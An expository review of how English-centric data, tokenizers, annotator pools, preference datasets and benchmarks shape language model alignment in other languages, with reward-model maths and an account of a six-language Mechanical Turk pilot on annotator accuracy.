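# English-Centric Assumptions in Language Technology and Their Effect on Alignment in Other Languages

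## How language models are aligned, and where English enters

Language technology is software that handles human language, such as translation systems, search engines and chatbots. Most of it now uses large language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. Developers build these models mainly with English text, labels and tests, but people use them in many other languages. An English-centric assumption is a design choice that suits English and that developers apply to other languages without checking whether it suits those languages.

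Alignment is the later part of a model's training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant that gives helpful answers and refuses harmful requests. It relies on judgements of what makes a good answer, so the result depends on who judges and in which language.

English is overrepresented in the data available for training language models. It has 18.5% of the world's speakers, but 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl (a public archive of the web) and 57.4% of the volume of datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Spanish has 6.8% of speakers and 0.2% of dataset volume. The 0.2% understates the amount of Spanish data because another 35% of the volume is in multilingual datasets, but the multilingual datasets that include English outweigh those that don't by nearly six to one.

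Researchers call a language high-resource if it has a lot of digital text and labelled data, and low-resource if it has little. The terms refer to the amount of data, not the number of speakers. Arabic, for example, has 4.1% of speakers but 0.7% of Common Crawl pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the web text low-resource languages do have is also much noisier than English web text.

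### Pretraining and the tokenizer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web text. Developers choose the text but seldom publish its mix of languages. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates the mix from what models write. Takase and Honda had several downloadable models each generate 100,000 stretches of text without a prompt, then used a program to identify the language of each. English made up 92.3% of the output from Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% from Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% from Alibaba's Qwen 3, where Chinese made up most of the rest. In a sample of Common Crawl, the English share was 43.0%.

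Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, whose developers published their language mix. The estimated ranking of languages matched the published one well, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for one version of the model and 0.80 for another. This supports the order of the languages more firmly than the exact percentages. Still, the gap between 43% and 73% or more is wide enough to suggest that developers weight their data toward English well beyond its share of the web.

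Before text reaches the model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from a body of text, and *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) explains that English dominates this text, so the same content splits into more tokens in other languages. *Inherited Weights* (2026) measures this effect as a tokenization premium, which is the number of tokens a text needs in a given language divided by the number it needs in English. At a premium of 2, a user who pays by the token pays twice as much as for the same text in English, and only half as much content fits in the model's context window.

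*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a premium above 1 for every language other than English under every tokenizer it tested. For Bengali, the premium was 1.56 with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 4.5 with those of two downloadable models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Since the language is the same in each case, most of the larger premium comes from the developers' choices. Differences in script don't fully explain the premiums either, since Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, had the highest premium under GPT-4o's tokenizer.

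### Example answers and preference data

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with further questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other language models. A bias towards English in those models can therefore pass to the new one.

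English can also enter through the choice of training settings. Teams often train several versions of a model with different learning rates (which control the size of each adjustment to the model) and, as Lambert describes, keep the version that scores best on held-out tests. If those tests are in English, the team has picked the best settings for English without checking how well they work for other languages, such as Thai.

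The next step is to collect preference data. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they think is better. Judging answers is easier than writing them, which is much of the method's appeal, but Lambert estimates that collecting good data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Without this information, it is hard for outsiders to compare the annotators behind one language with those behind another.

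Human preference data is even scarcer in languages other than English. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) treat this unequal supply as the central obstacle to aligning models in low-resource languages. They designed their method to work with as few as 100 judgements in the target language.

A common way round the shortage is to translate. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used an OpenAI model to translate 3,000 items from UltraFeedback, a popular English preference dataset, into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did much the same on a larger scale, translating 86,000 items from five English datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Translation is cheap, and it gives every language the same items, which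 is useful in a controlled experiment. But it assumes that the better of two English answers is still the better one in Swahili, and no Swahili speaker has been asked. That assumption is fairly safe for a question about arithmetic, but much less so for one about how to address a mother-in-law.

The English in public fine-tuning and alignment data is mostly American. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched 21 of these datasets for 1,813 pairs of equivalent American and British forms. The American form accounted for 76% of the matches overall and 81% in the data on preferences, rewards and safety. It was the more common form in all 21 datasets.

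### The reward model

Annotators cannot score every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to score answers in their place. This reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it by giving the fine-tuned language model a small output layer that produces the score.

The standard way to train it rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose each answer has some hidden strength p. The model takes the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j to be p_i / (p_i + p_j). Now write each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i). The probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the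 scores counts, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

If an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1.5. The model then gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator had clicked on B by mistake, the gap would be −1.5, the probability about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Training responds to the slope of the loss, so the mistaken label would push these scores about four and a half times as hard as the correct one.

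Careless annotation shrinks the gap between the scores a reward model learns to give two responses. If nine in ten annotators prefer response A to response B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. If careless work reduces that majority to six in ten, the best gap falls to log 1.5, or about 0.4. The reward model still scores A higher, but by a margin that other errors can easily outweigh. Hiring more annotators of the same kind makes the estimate steadier but doesn't widen the gap, and it doesn't correct a mistake that the guidelines lead everyone to make.

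The reward model is itself a language model, so how well it processes Turkish depends on its pretraining text and tokenizer, even though the formula doesn't refer to any language.

Developers may be able to train a model or reward model in one language and use it in another. The source language is the language of the labelled training data, and the target language is the one in which developers use or test the result. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer when there was no labelled data in the target language. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to alignment by training a reward model on judgements of answers in one language, such as English, and using it to improve a model's answers in another, such as Spanish. They expected this to work because pretraining in many languages gives the reward model some command of both languages, and because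 a good English answer is usually still good when translated into Spanish. They acknowledged that the second reason is weaker for tasks that depend on culture.

### Optimising against the reward model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The language model generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged but requires more computation at every use; Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers per prompt. The method can only select from the answers the model generates, so if the model writes poor Vietnamese, even a perfect reward model can only return the best of its poor answers.

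Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely in the first place. In its usual form, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β [ log π(y | x) − log π_SFT(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before this stage. The bracket grows as the model drifts from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. Without some such brake, training tends to find answers that score well and are not good, because the reward model is only an approximation of the annotators. An alternative called direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the preference pairs directly.

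Current recipes are longer than this. Lambert describes many rounds of training, several specialist models merged into one, and a large share of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. AI feedback often replaces human annotators. Learning from preferences remains a core stage, and it depends more than the others on somebody's idea of a good answer.

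### Test sets and judges

Developers then test the model, and the results determine which version they release and which methods other people copy. Takase and Honda note that test-makers commonly write reasoning questions in English first and translate them afterwards. Translated tests keep their original subject matter. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, includes questions on American history and law. A model can do well on the Korean version of such a test without knowing much that a Korean would expect it to know.

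Open-ended answers need a judge, which is often another language model, known as an LLM judge. This model has been through a similar training pipeline, so a bias towards English in training can reappear in its judgments. Written rating guidelines can also carry assumptions about English. Wu and colleagues had judges compare summaries in six languages. Their published instructions define a coherent summary as one that is easy to understand and "free of English errors", even for Turkish and Vietnamese. The researchers had adapted the wording from earlier work and kept a phrase written for English summaries. The effect was probably small, since the same instructions name the language of the summary.

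### Two explanations and three claims

When Wu and colleagues compared source languages, English reward models often transferred best, even to other target languages. They suggested two possible causes but tested neither. The first is that English may have more and better annotators, for which they cited a 2022 survey of multilingual datasets by Xinyan Yu and colleagues. The second is that the methods may contain implicit modelling assumptions that suit English, for which they cited a 2019 analysis of parsing experiments by Chris Dyer and colleagues.

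The remedy depends on the cause. If annotators are the cause, recruiting more people in other languages, paying them properly and writing guidelines for them should fix the problem. If the cause lies in the methods, even perfect Turkish labels would yield less than English ones. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some solutions before it sees any data, and researchers who test their ideas on English will tend to keep the methods whose bias happens to fit English. Both explanations could be true.

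There are also other possible explanations. Hong and colleagues propose that training on English labels does less to disturb what the model learned in pretraining than training on other languages does. Another possible explanation is the amount of English in the pretraining text, which fits neither of the original explanations neatly because it is a matter of data but has nothing to do with annotators.

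Three claims about English are easy to confuse. The first is that English is favoured, meaning that the data and design choices suit it. The figures on pretraining text and tokenizers support this directly. The second, narrower claim is that English is the best source language, meaning that for a given target language, English labels produce a better model than labels in any other language, including the target language itself. Only an experiment that varies the source language can show this. The third is that users of other languages get worse service. In Takase and Honda's tests, one version of Qwen 3 solved 95.6% of a set of school mathematics problems in English and 74.4% of the same problems in Swahili. This gap supports the third claim, but it doesn't show which language would make the best source.

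Each of these can be true without the others. Developers could favour English at every step and still find that Spanish labels work better than English ones for Italian. If English is the best source for Swahili, Swahili speakers gain from its use, but English speakers may gain more from the same labels. Training on English alone could improve answers in every language while widening the gap in quality between languages.

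## Surveys of research papers, datasets and the people who label them

Counting papers, datasets and annotators can partly test both explanations that Wu and colleagues proposed. If English has more annotators, surveys of datasets and annotator pools should show it, and if researchers have fitted their methods to English, most of their experiments should be on English.

### Research papers

The main conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the research field behind language technology, are those of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In a 2019 article for the online magazine The Gradient, the linguist Emily Bender compared several counts of the languages studied at these conferences. Of the papers counted, 87% studied English at ACL 2004 and 90% at ACL 2016. Chinese came second both times, with 9% and 13%.

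Bender warns that the counts are not directly comparable. For ACL 2008, Sabrina Mielke found 87% English and Bender found 63%, because Mielke calculated a share of papers and Bender a share of studies. Mielke's figures also include papers that cover English alongside another language, so her ACL 2012 figures of 86% for English and 23% for Chinese add up to more than 100%.

Many papers on English also never name the language. Since 2011, Bender has urged researchers to name it, a practice her colleagues now call the Bender Rule. *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction* (Gagnier and Kirubakaran, 2026) measured how reliably people and language models can identify the languages a paper studies despite such omissions. Two people read the same 431 papers and listed the languages each one studied. Their lists matched exactly for 73.2% of the papers, and they agreed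 less often about English than about Chinese or Arabic. The best language model matched the final list for 64.6% of the papers in a test set.

*Square One Bias in NLP* (2022) is named after what it calls the field's standard experiment, which tests on English and aims only for accuracy. For the study, researchers classified by hand the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021 and found that 69.4% tested on English alone. None of the papers in the track for translation and multilingual work did so, and without that track the share rises to about 79%. It was higher still in the areas closest to alignment: 38 of 42 papers on dialogue systems, 16 of 18 on interpretability (how a model arrives at its output) and 5 of 6 on ethics. Fewer than 1% of the papers combined any two of multilingual work, fairness and interpretability, so almost none examined whether a method for making models fairer also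 worked in a language such as Hindi.

In the newest large count, *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify the languages studied in 7,906 papers from NLP conferences between 2023 and 2025. English was the only language in 6,152 papers (78%). Another 350 (4%) studied only one language other than English, Chinese in about half the cases, and 903 (11%) named several languages. The rest either claimed to be multilingual without naming the languages or involved no human language. The model worked mainly from titles and abstracts, and its answers matched human labels for 93 of 100 test papers.

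| Papers counted | English share | What the share measures | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2004 | 87% | Papers that include English | Mielke |
| ACL 2008 | 87% | Papers that include English | Mielke |
| ACL 2008 | 63% | Studies of English | Bender |
| ACL 2016 | 90% | Papers that include English | Mielke |
| ACL 2021 talks | 69% | Papers on English alone | *Square One Bias in NLP* |
| NLP conferences, 2023–2025 | 78% | Papers on English alone | Barkhordar and colleagues |

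These figures don't establish a trend, because the definitions and the selection of papers change from row to row. The results also depend on the venue. Gagnier and Kirubakaran drew their 431 papers at random from the ACL's whole archive and marked English as a language of study in only 204. English is therefore most dominant at the leading conferences, where new methods also tend to attract the most attention.

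Safety research follows the same pattern. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as many on English as on Chinese. The gap between English and other languages grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language. A later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), excluded English-only studies, but English was still the most common language in the benchmarks, alignment methods and attacks it covered. This is partly expected, because a study of Swahili, for example, will often include English for comparison.

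Reviewers may help to keep the English share high. Barkhordar and colleagues also looked for reviews that judged a paper by its choice of language and ignored its aims, either by criticizing it unfairly or by giving it unearned praise for choosing a neglected language. One reviewer, for instance, wanted Japanese experiments added to a paper that was explicitly about Korean. A language model found such comments in 0.4% of 12,125 reviews of English-only papers and in 14.8% of 676 reviews of papers on one other language. In the second group, 71 reviews contained unfair criticism and 31 contained unearned praise. Unfair criticism was also about three times as common in reviews of dataset papers as in reviews of papers on new models. The real effect may be larger, because most public reviews are of accepted papers.

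The second explanation is plausible, since roughly four in five conference papers test only on English. But the counts don't show that the methods researchers choose work worse in other languages, because a method picked for its English results could work just as well in Turkish.

### Datasets

*Beyond Counting Datasets* (Yu, Asai and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 156 labelled datasets that each cover at least one language other than English. Wu and colleagues cited this survey for their first explanation. Yu and colleagues compiled their list in December 2021 from the ACL's archive and Hugging Face, leaving out unlabelled text, translation data and datasets that involve images or speech. Three members of the team recorded 13 attributes of each dataset by hand, including its task, its size, the sources of its text and labels, any use of translation, and why its makers built it.

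The datasets cover 222 languages, with an average of 5.6 datasets per language. Yu and colleagues consider that average misleading because 68% of the languages had no manually annotated data. For most of those languages, a program had produced every label. A program can, for example, treat the bullet points in a news article as its summary, even if they leave out background a reader would need. Automatic labels tend to be noisy, and dataset makers often release them without the checks they apply to human labels.

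Automatic labels were less common in high-resource languages. In the ten languages with the most datasets, an average of 43.4% of the datasets had only automatic labels, compared with 84.9% across all languages. Datasets in low-resource languages were not necessarily smaller, since a program can label 10,000 examples about as easily as 100. A large dataset in a low-resource language may therefore contain no human judgement. Of the 81 datasets with more than 10,000 examples, 35 had automatic labels.

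The text was also often reused from other sources. Only 40 languages (18%) had any text that people had written for the task. Wikipedia supplied text in 184 languages and was the only source for many of them, but its articles bear little resemblance to what people type into a chatbot.

Of the 156 datasets, 33 involved translation. The share was 61.9% (13 of 21) among datasets built to study cross-lingual transfer, but only 8.5% among those for a single task in a single language. This complicates experiments on how well training in English carries over to other languages, because a test made of translated English may favour a model trained on English. *Square One Bias in NLP* also warns that translations tend to keep the word order and word choices of the original, so tests made from them typically overestimate how well transfer works.

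More recent surveys found that translation is still the main way to build multilingual tests. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 recent benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% of these combinations came from translation. This figure can't be compared directly with the 33 in 156 from the earlier survey, because a dataset translated into fifty languages counts fifty times, but it is a better guide to what a speaker of any one language is likely to find. Tests based on local culture existed mainly in a few community projects that covered few languages.

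Translated tests also seem to be less informative. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), which covers benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024, found that tests adapted to a particular place agreed better with local people's judgements (a score of 0.68) than translated tests did (0.47). English was still overrepresented in the collection, even though its compilers had set out to study benchmarks in other languages.

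Outside this group of benchmarks, most of the world's languages have almost no datasets. *QQ* (2026) reports that most languages appear in very few datasets on Hugging Face or none. *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) cautions that such catalogues give an incomplete picture of the data available for a language. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own search, which found nothing in any of ten indigenous American languages that other researchers had recently studied.

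Downloads give some idea of which datasets people use. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports that English datasets made up 79.4% of all dataset downloads from Hugging Face up to a count in November 2025, but 67.6% of those in the month before the count. Multilingual datasets that include English accounted for most of the difference, with 20.1% of that month's downloads compared with 11.8% overall. The share for multilingual datasets without English rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%.

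### Researchers and annotators

Yu and colleagues then examined why some languages have more datasets than others by comparing the number of datasets in each language with the supply of several things that dataset builders need. In the correlations below, 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

| What a dataset builder needs | How Yu and colleagues estimated it | Correlation with number of datasets |
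|---|---|---|
| Researchers who speak the language | Papers submitted to ACL 2020 from countries where it is common | 0.57 (0.71 for manually annotated datasets) |
| Crowdworkers | Workers on the platform Prolific with that first language | 0.58 (0.59 for crowdsourced datasets) |
| Web text | Size of the language's share of mC4, a large web collection | 0.79 |
| Encyclopedia text | Number of Wikipedia articles | 0.77 |

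Languages with more annotators have more datasets, as the first explanation predicts. But the number of datasets correlates more strongly with the amount of text than with the number of annotators, and all three probably depend on how rich and well connected a language's speakers are. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a lack of researchers may leave a language without datasets, or researchers may avoid a language because it has none. Yu and colleagues write that the availability of researchers affects the availability of datasets, which is plausible, but a correlation cannot establish it.

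The correlations are also weak evidence against the idea that a shortage of crowdworkers is what held datasets back. If it were, the correlation should be clearly stronger for datasets that crowdworkers labelled, but it is 0.59 for those and 0.58 for datasets of all kinds. The estimates are rough, however, so comparing them can't settle much. Counting researchers by country, for example, credits a Turkish speaker in Munich to German.

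Prolific is a website where researchers pay people to answer surveys and label data. In January 2022 it had 136,884 active workers, of whom 93,056 (68%) spoke English as their first language. Spanish was the first language of 9,060 workers, Chinese of 1,241, Hindi of 245, Japanese of 95, and Swahili and Welsh of 89 each. A researcher who needed 200 native speakers of Japanese could not have found them there. These counts don't include workers who became fluent in a language later in life.

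Researchers might have found annotators elsewhere, because a count of Prolific workers misses everyone on other platforms, including the domestic ones that Russian and South Korean researchers use. Japanese had only 95 workers on Prolific but 3.1% of the dataset volume on Hugging Face in late 2025, more than any other single language except English. Much of that volume may be unlabelled text, so it doesn't prove that Japanese annotators are plentiful, but it shows that a language can have a lot of data even when few of its speakers work on an English-language platform.

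The size of a pool also doesn't show how accurately its members work. Yu and colleagues examined accuracy separately, in a small experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

For *Building Better*, Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024) surveyed NLP researchers and annotators who work on under-served languages, and received 81 responses covering more than 70 languages. From a list of possible limitations in existing resources, 78% chose a lack of data, 58% chose data that didn't represent the language well, such as stilted translations, and 54% chose poorly performing tools. Only 25% chose low-quality annotation.

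These answers support the "more annotators" part of the first explanation more than the "better annotators" part. Respondents reported that Mechanical Turk and Prolific have too few speakers of their languages, so researchers recruit through friends, colleagues and online volunteer communities. Some projects settle for people from roughly the right region. Ousidhoum and colleagues describe projects that treat all North African Arabic as one variety, sometimes to make a dataset look larger. Even a careful, well-paid annotator recruited this way could mislabel a sentence in a dialect they don't speak.

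Payment is often a problem too. More than two-thirds of respondents had at least once not received proper payment or authorship credit for their work. Some had received company merchandise for months of labelling. This suggests that the supply of annotators is not fixed, since some people who could do the work have good reason to refuse the next request. The sample was small and self-selected, and Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

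### Preference and safety data

Most datasets in these surveys were built for older tasks, such as deciding whether a product review is positive. Alignment data is a newer and smaller category, and its mix of languages depends heavily on how its makers collected it.

One large public source is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. *mR3* (2025) reports that in a release of about 140,000 votes in 126 languages, 52% were in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. The other 122 languages shared about a quarter of the votes. Polish has far fewer speakers than Chinese or Spanish, so its second place must reflect who happened to visit the site. HelpSteer3-Preference, whose judges were chosen with more care, has about 40,000 human-labelled pairs in 13 languages, but multilingual prompts make up only one of its four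 parts.

Other collections cover more languages with fewer examples in each. Meta's *MENLO* (2025) contains 6,423 human-labelled pairs in 47 language varieties, an average of about 137 each, which is only just above the 100 judgements that Lin and colleagues took as their working minimum. The annotators followed detailed guidelines on what makes an answer sound native, and they agreed closely with one another. Good annotation is therefore possible well beyond English if a company is willing to organise it. LLM judges did worse than the human annotators on the same pairs, so using them instead would have lowered the quality.

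Single-language projects can go into more depth, but they run into the recruitment problem that Ousidhoum and colleagues describe. *IndoPref* (2025), a human-labelled preference dataset for Indonesian, acknowledges that it had few annotators, from a fairly narrow section of the population. Indonesia has hundreds of local languages and a wide range of religious and regional customs, so a small group's idea of a good answer may not be widely shared even within the country.

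*CAPO* (2025) listed four earlier projects that had created multilingual preference data and reported that none had released it. It instead used human translators' corrections of machine translations from English into eight languages, treating the corrected version as the preferred answer and the raw machine output as the rejected one. These corrections reflect real human judgements of accuracy and fluency, but they don't show which answer is more helpful or less harmful.

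Researchers often rely on English data for safety work. PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used set of preference pairs about harmful requests, is in English. *MPO* (2025) used Google Translate to put 100 of the dataset's items into each of the other languages it tested. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, describes safety alignment as focused mainly on English or on one language at a time.

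Developers publish little that would confirm or refute this for their own models. Yong and colleagues examined the reports on 24 leading models and found that only five described any multilingual safety training. The other developers may have done some without mentioning it.

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 20 safety datasets one language at a time, for Hausa, Swahili and French. They warn that a dataset advertised as having 20,000 examples in 14 languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them, checked by a single person. They found that some text described by its makers as written by native speakers was translated from English, and that several datasets presented as separate reused the same raw text with new labels. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written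 in Hausa or Swahili.

Their audit compared Hausa and Swahili material that a single project had translated and checked in exactly the same way. The Swahili comfortably passed the project's own quality threshold, while part of the Hausa fell below it. Since the procedure was the same, the difference probably came from the translation software or a shortage of people to correct its output. Hausa speakers would get worse data in this case even if every annotator did the job properly.

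Onuoha and colleagues also found that dataset makers were least likely to report agreement between annotators for the language with the fewest resources. They sometimes had a decent reason for using only one annotator, such as sparing a second person from reading hundreds of abusive messages. But without a second opinion, users of the dataset can't tell how many of its labels are correct.

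## A crowdsourcing experiment on annotator quality in six languages

In a pilot study on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, Yu and colleagues tested how accurately annotators label text. They posted Amazon product reviews in English, Spanish, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and asked workers to mark each review as very negative, somewhat negative, somewhat positive or very positive. They used the reviewer's own star rating as the correct answer. They meant the task to be trivial for a native speaker and hard for anyone else.

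The experiment used 20 reviews in each language, five for each rating of one, two, four and five stars. Ten workers labelled each review, giving 200 labels per language. Workers needed a 95% approval rate on earlier tasks and had to be in the United States or one of the five countries with the most speakers of the language. For Spanish, German, French and Chinese, Yu and colleagues then posted the same task again for workers who also held Mechanical Turk's basic language qualification. The platform had no such qualification for Japanese or English.

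The table gives the share of labels that correctly separated positive reviews from negative ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Language | Accuracy without the qualification | Accuracy with the qualification | Labels collected with the qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.0% | Not available | – |
| Spanish | 51.5% | 95.0% | 140 |
| German | 48.5% | 95.0% | 40 |
| French | 57.0% | 100% | 60 |
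| Japanese | 65.5% | Not available | – |
| Chinese | 53.5% | 80.0% | 30 |

Without the qualification, English workers did far better than the others, who averaged 55.2%. The German labels were slightly less accurate than coin tosses. Someone who knew no German could have labeled most of the reviews correctly with a translation program, so these results suggest that many workers didn't read the reviews. Japanese workers came closest to the English ones, and were slightly ahead on the finer four-way choice, with 44.0% against 42.0%, where guessing would score 25%.

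With the qualification, workers in the four languages together got 255 of 270 labels right (94%), compared with 154 of 200 (77%) for the unscreened English workers. Only the workers had changed, while the languages and reviews stayed the same. The gap therefore came from how the platform selected workers, since it did have competent Spanish and German speakers. This narrows the first explanation for English's success as a source language. Researchers who used Mechanical Turk's ordinary settings in 2022 would probably have got better labels in English than in other languages, but they could have got good labels in those languages too by screening workers.

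Screening slowed the work, however. Without the qualification, workers finished the English task in 50 minutes and the Chinese one in about seven hours. With it, no language reached 200 labels before the task expired after four days. The qualification also added a dollar to the cost of each assignment. Yu and colleagues suspect that many fluent workers lacked the qualification because it was unclear how to get it. A researcher with a deadline would have been tempted to skip the screening or work in English.

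### The translation check

Workers labelling languages other than English also had to translate a sentence about Washington, D.C., into that language without using a translation program. Yu and colleagues compared their translations with the output of Google, Microsoft and DeepL. They report that 33% of workers without the qualification had pasted in a machine translation, compared with 7% of those with it. A similar study in 2014 found 10%.

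The 33% figure for machine translation may be too low. The published German form has ten reviews, so 200 labels per language would come from 20 completed forms, or 100 forms across the five languages other than English. The results list 40 machine translations, which is 40% of those 100 forms. The 33% figure appears to include the 20 English forms, which had no sentence to translate.

The check also helped to identify accurate workers. When Yu and colleagues kept only the forms with an original and at least partly correct translation, accuracy outside English rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Some of the rise probably came from the qualified workers, who mostly passed the check and so accounted for a larger share of the remaining forms. Still, a test like this can be useful in a language such as Japanese, for which the platform offered no qualification.

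### Limits of the pilot

The samples are tiny. The results with the qualification come from 14 forms in Spanish, six in French, four in German and three in Chinese, with ten reviews per form. One more mistake would have put the Chinese score just below the English one. The improvements of more than 40 points in Spanish, German and French are hard to attribute to luck, but the exact percentages are unreliable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study is needed to confirm their conclusions.

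The lack of a screened English group is a more serious problem, because English workers might not still lead if everyone faced the same screening. They got 23% of the labels wrong on an easy task, so better selection would probably have helped them too. Judging whether a customer liked a product is also much simpler than choosing between two long answers to a medical question. Finally, the pilot covers only one platform in 2022, before workers could use ChatGPT to do the task for them.

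### How wrong labels weaken a reward model

Errors like these would also weaken a reward model. Suppose competent readers prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices learns a score gap of log(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39. Now suppose annotators get a share η of the labels backwards at random. The share of labels in favour of A becomes

0.80 × (1 − η) + 0.20 × η

The first term counts the correct labels for A, and the second counts labels that should have gone to B. With 23% of labels backwards, A's share is 66.2%, and the gap falls to log(0.662 / 0.338), or 0.67.

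The table applies error rates from the pilot to this example. The last column shows roughly how many independent labels are needed for A's lead to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

| Labels backwards | Workers with a similar error rate in the pilot | Share of labels for A | Learned score gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 80.0% | 1.39 | 7 |
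| 5% | Qualified Spanish and German | 77.0% | 1.21 | 10 |
| 23% | English | 66.2% | 0.67 | 34 |
| 45% | Unqualified, other languages (average) | 53.0% | 0.12 | 1,100 |

A developer would need about 30 times as many labels at a 45% error rate as at the English error rate to be equally sure that A is better. Developers are least likely to have that many labels in low-resource languages.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the general formula in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* and tested the effect on real reward models. They reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in an English dataset of conversations with an assistant. They had each reward model pick the best of 20 answers, and asked GPT-5 whether the chosen answer was better than the language model's ordinary one. With a small Llama model, the chosen answer won 80.0% of the time with the original labels,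 78.3% with 20% reversed and 69.7% with 40% reversed. With a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 63.4%, 55.5% and 43.9%, so with 40% reversed, using the reward model was worse than using none. The original labels already contained mistakes, so the true error rates were higher than the percentages of labels reversed.

The example and the experiment both assume that errors are random and symmetric, with annotators as likely to mistake A for B as B for A. As long as fewer than half the labels are backwards, such errors shrink the gap but never reverse it. A shared bias can reverse it. If 40% of annotators always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is B, A's share falls to 48% and the reward model learns to prefer B.

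Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that complex or ambiguous prompts also attract more labelling errors. They used a program to flag suspicious labels in several popular datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer and 39.0% in HH-RLHF, both of which are in English and were labelled by people. The program can mistake an unusual but sincere opinion for an error, so these are rough estimates. Even so, a tenfold difference within English suggests that how a team collects its labels can matter a great deal, whatever the language.

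### Proficiency and diligence

An annotator can be good in several ways. Proficiency means understanding the language well enough to do the task, and diligence means making the effort. Agreement means reaching the same judgements as other annotators, and cultural fit means sharing the norms of the people who will use the model. The Mechanical Turk pilot measured a mixture of proficiency and diligence, so a worker who didn't know French would have scored about the same as one who knew it but clicked at random.

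Proficient speakers are still hard to find for some languages. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models translate text in images, couldn't recruit fluent reviewers for all of its languages. Where it couldn't, people who knew a related language checked the work with dictionaries and AI tools, which the paper acknowledges doesn't guarantee equal quality across languages. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a test of everyday knowledge in many cultures, used Prolific for French, Australian English and Japanese, but had to recruit annotators for low-resource languages directly.

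Annotators working in other languages often need English as well. The pilot's translation check started from an English sentence. In a larger project, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, and the guidelines make no exception for people judging Korean or Vietnamese answers. This helps managers check the work, but it excludes anyone who speaks only Korean, and people who know English well may not have typical preferences.

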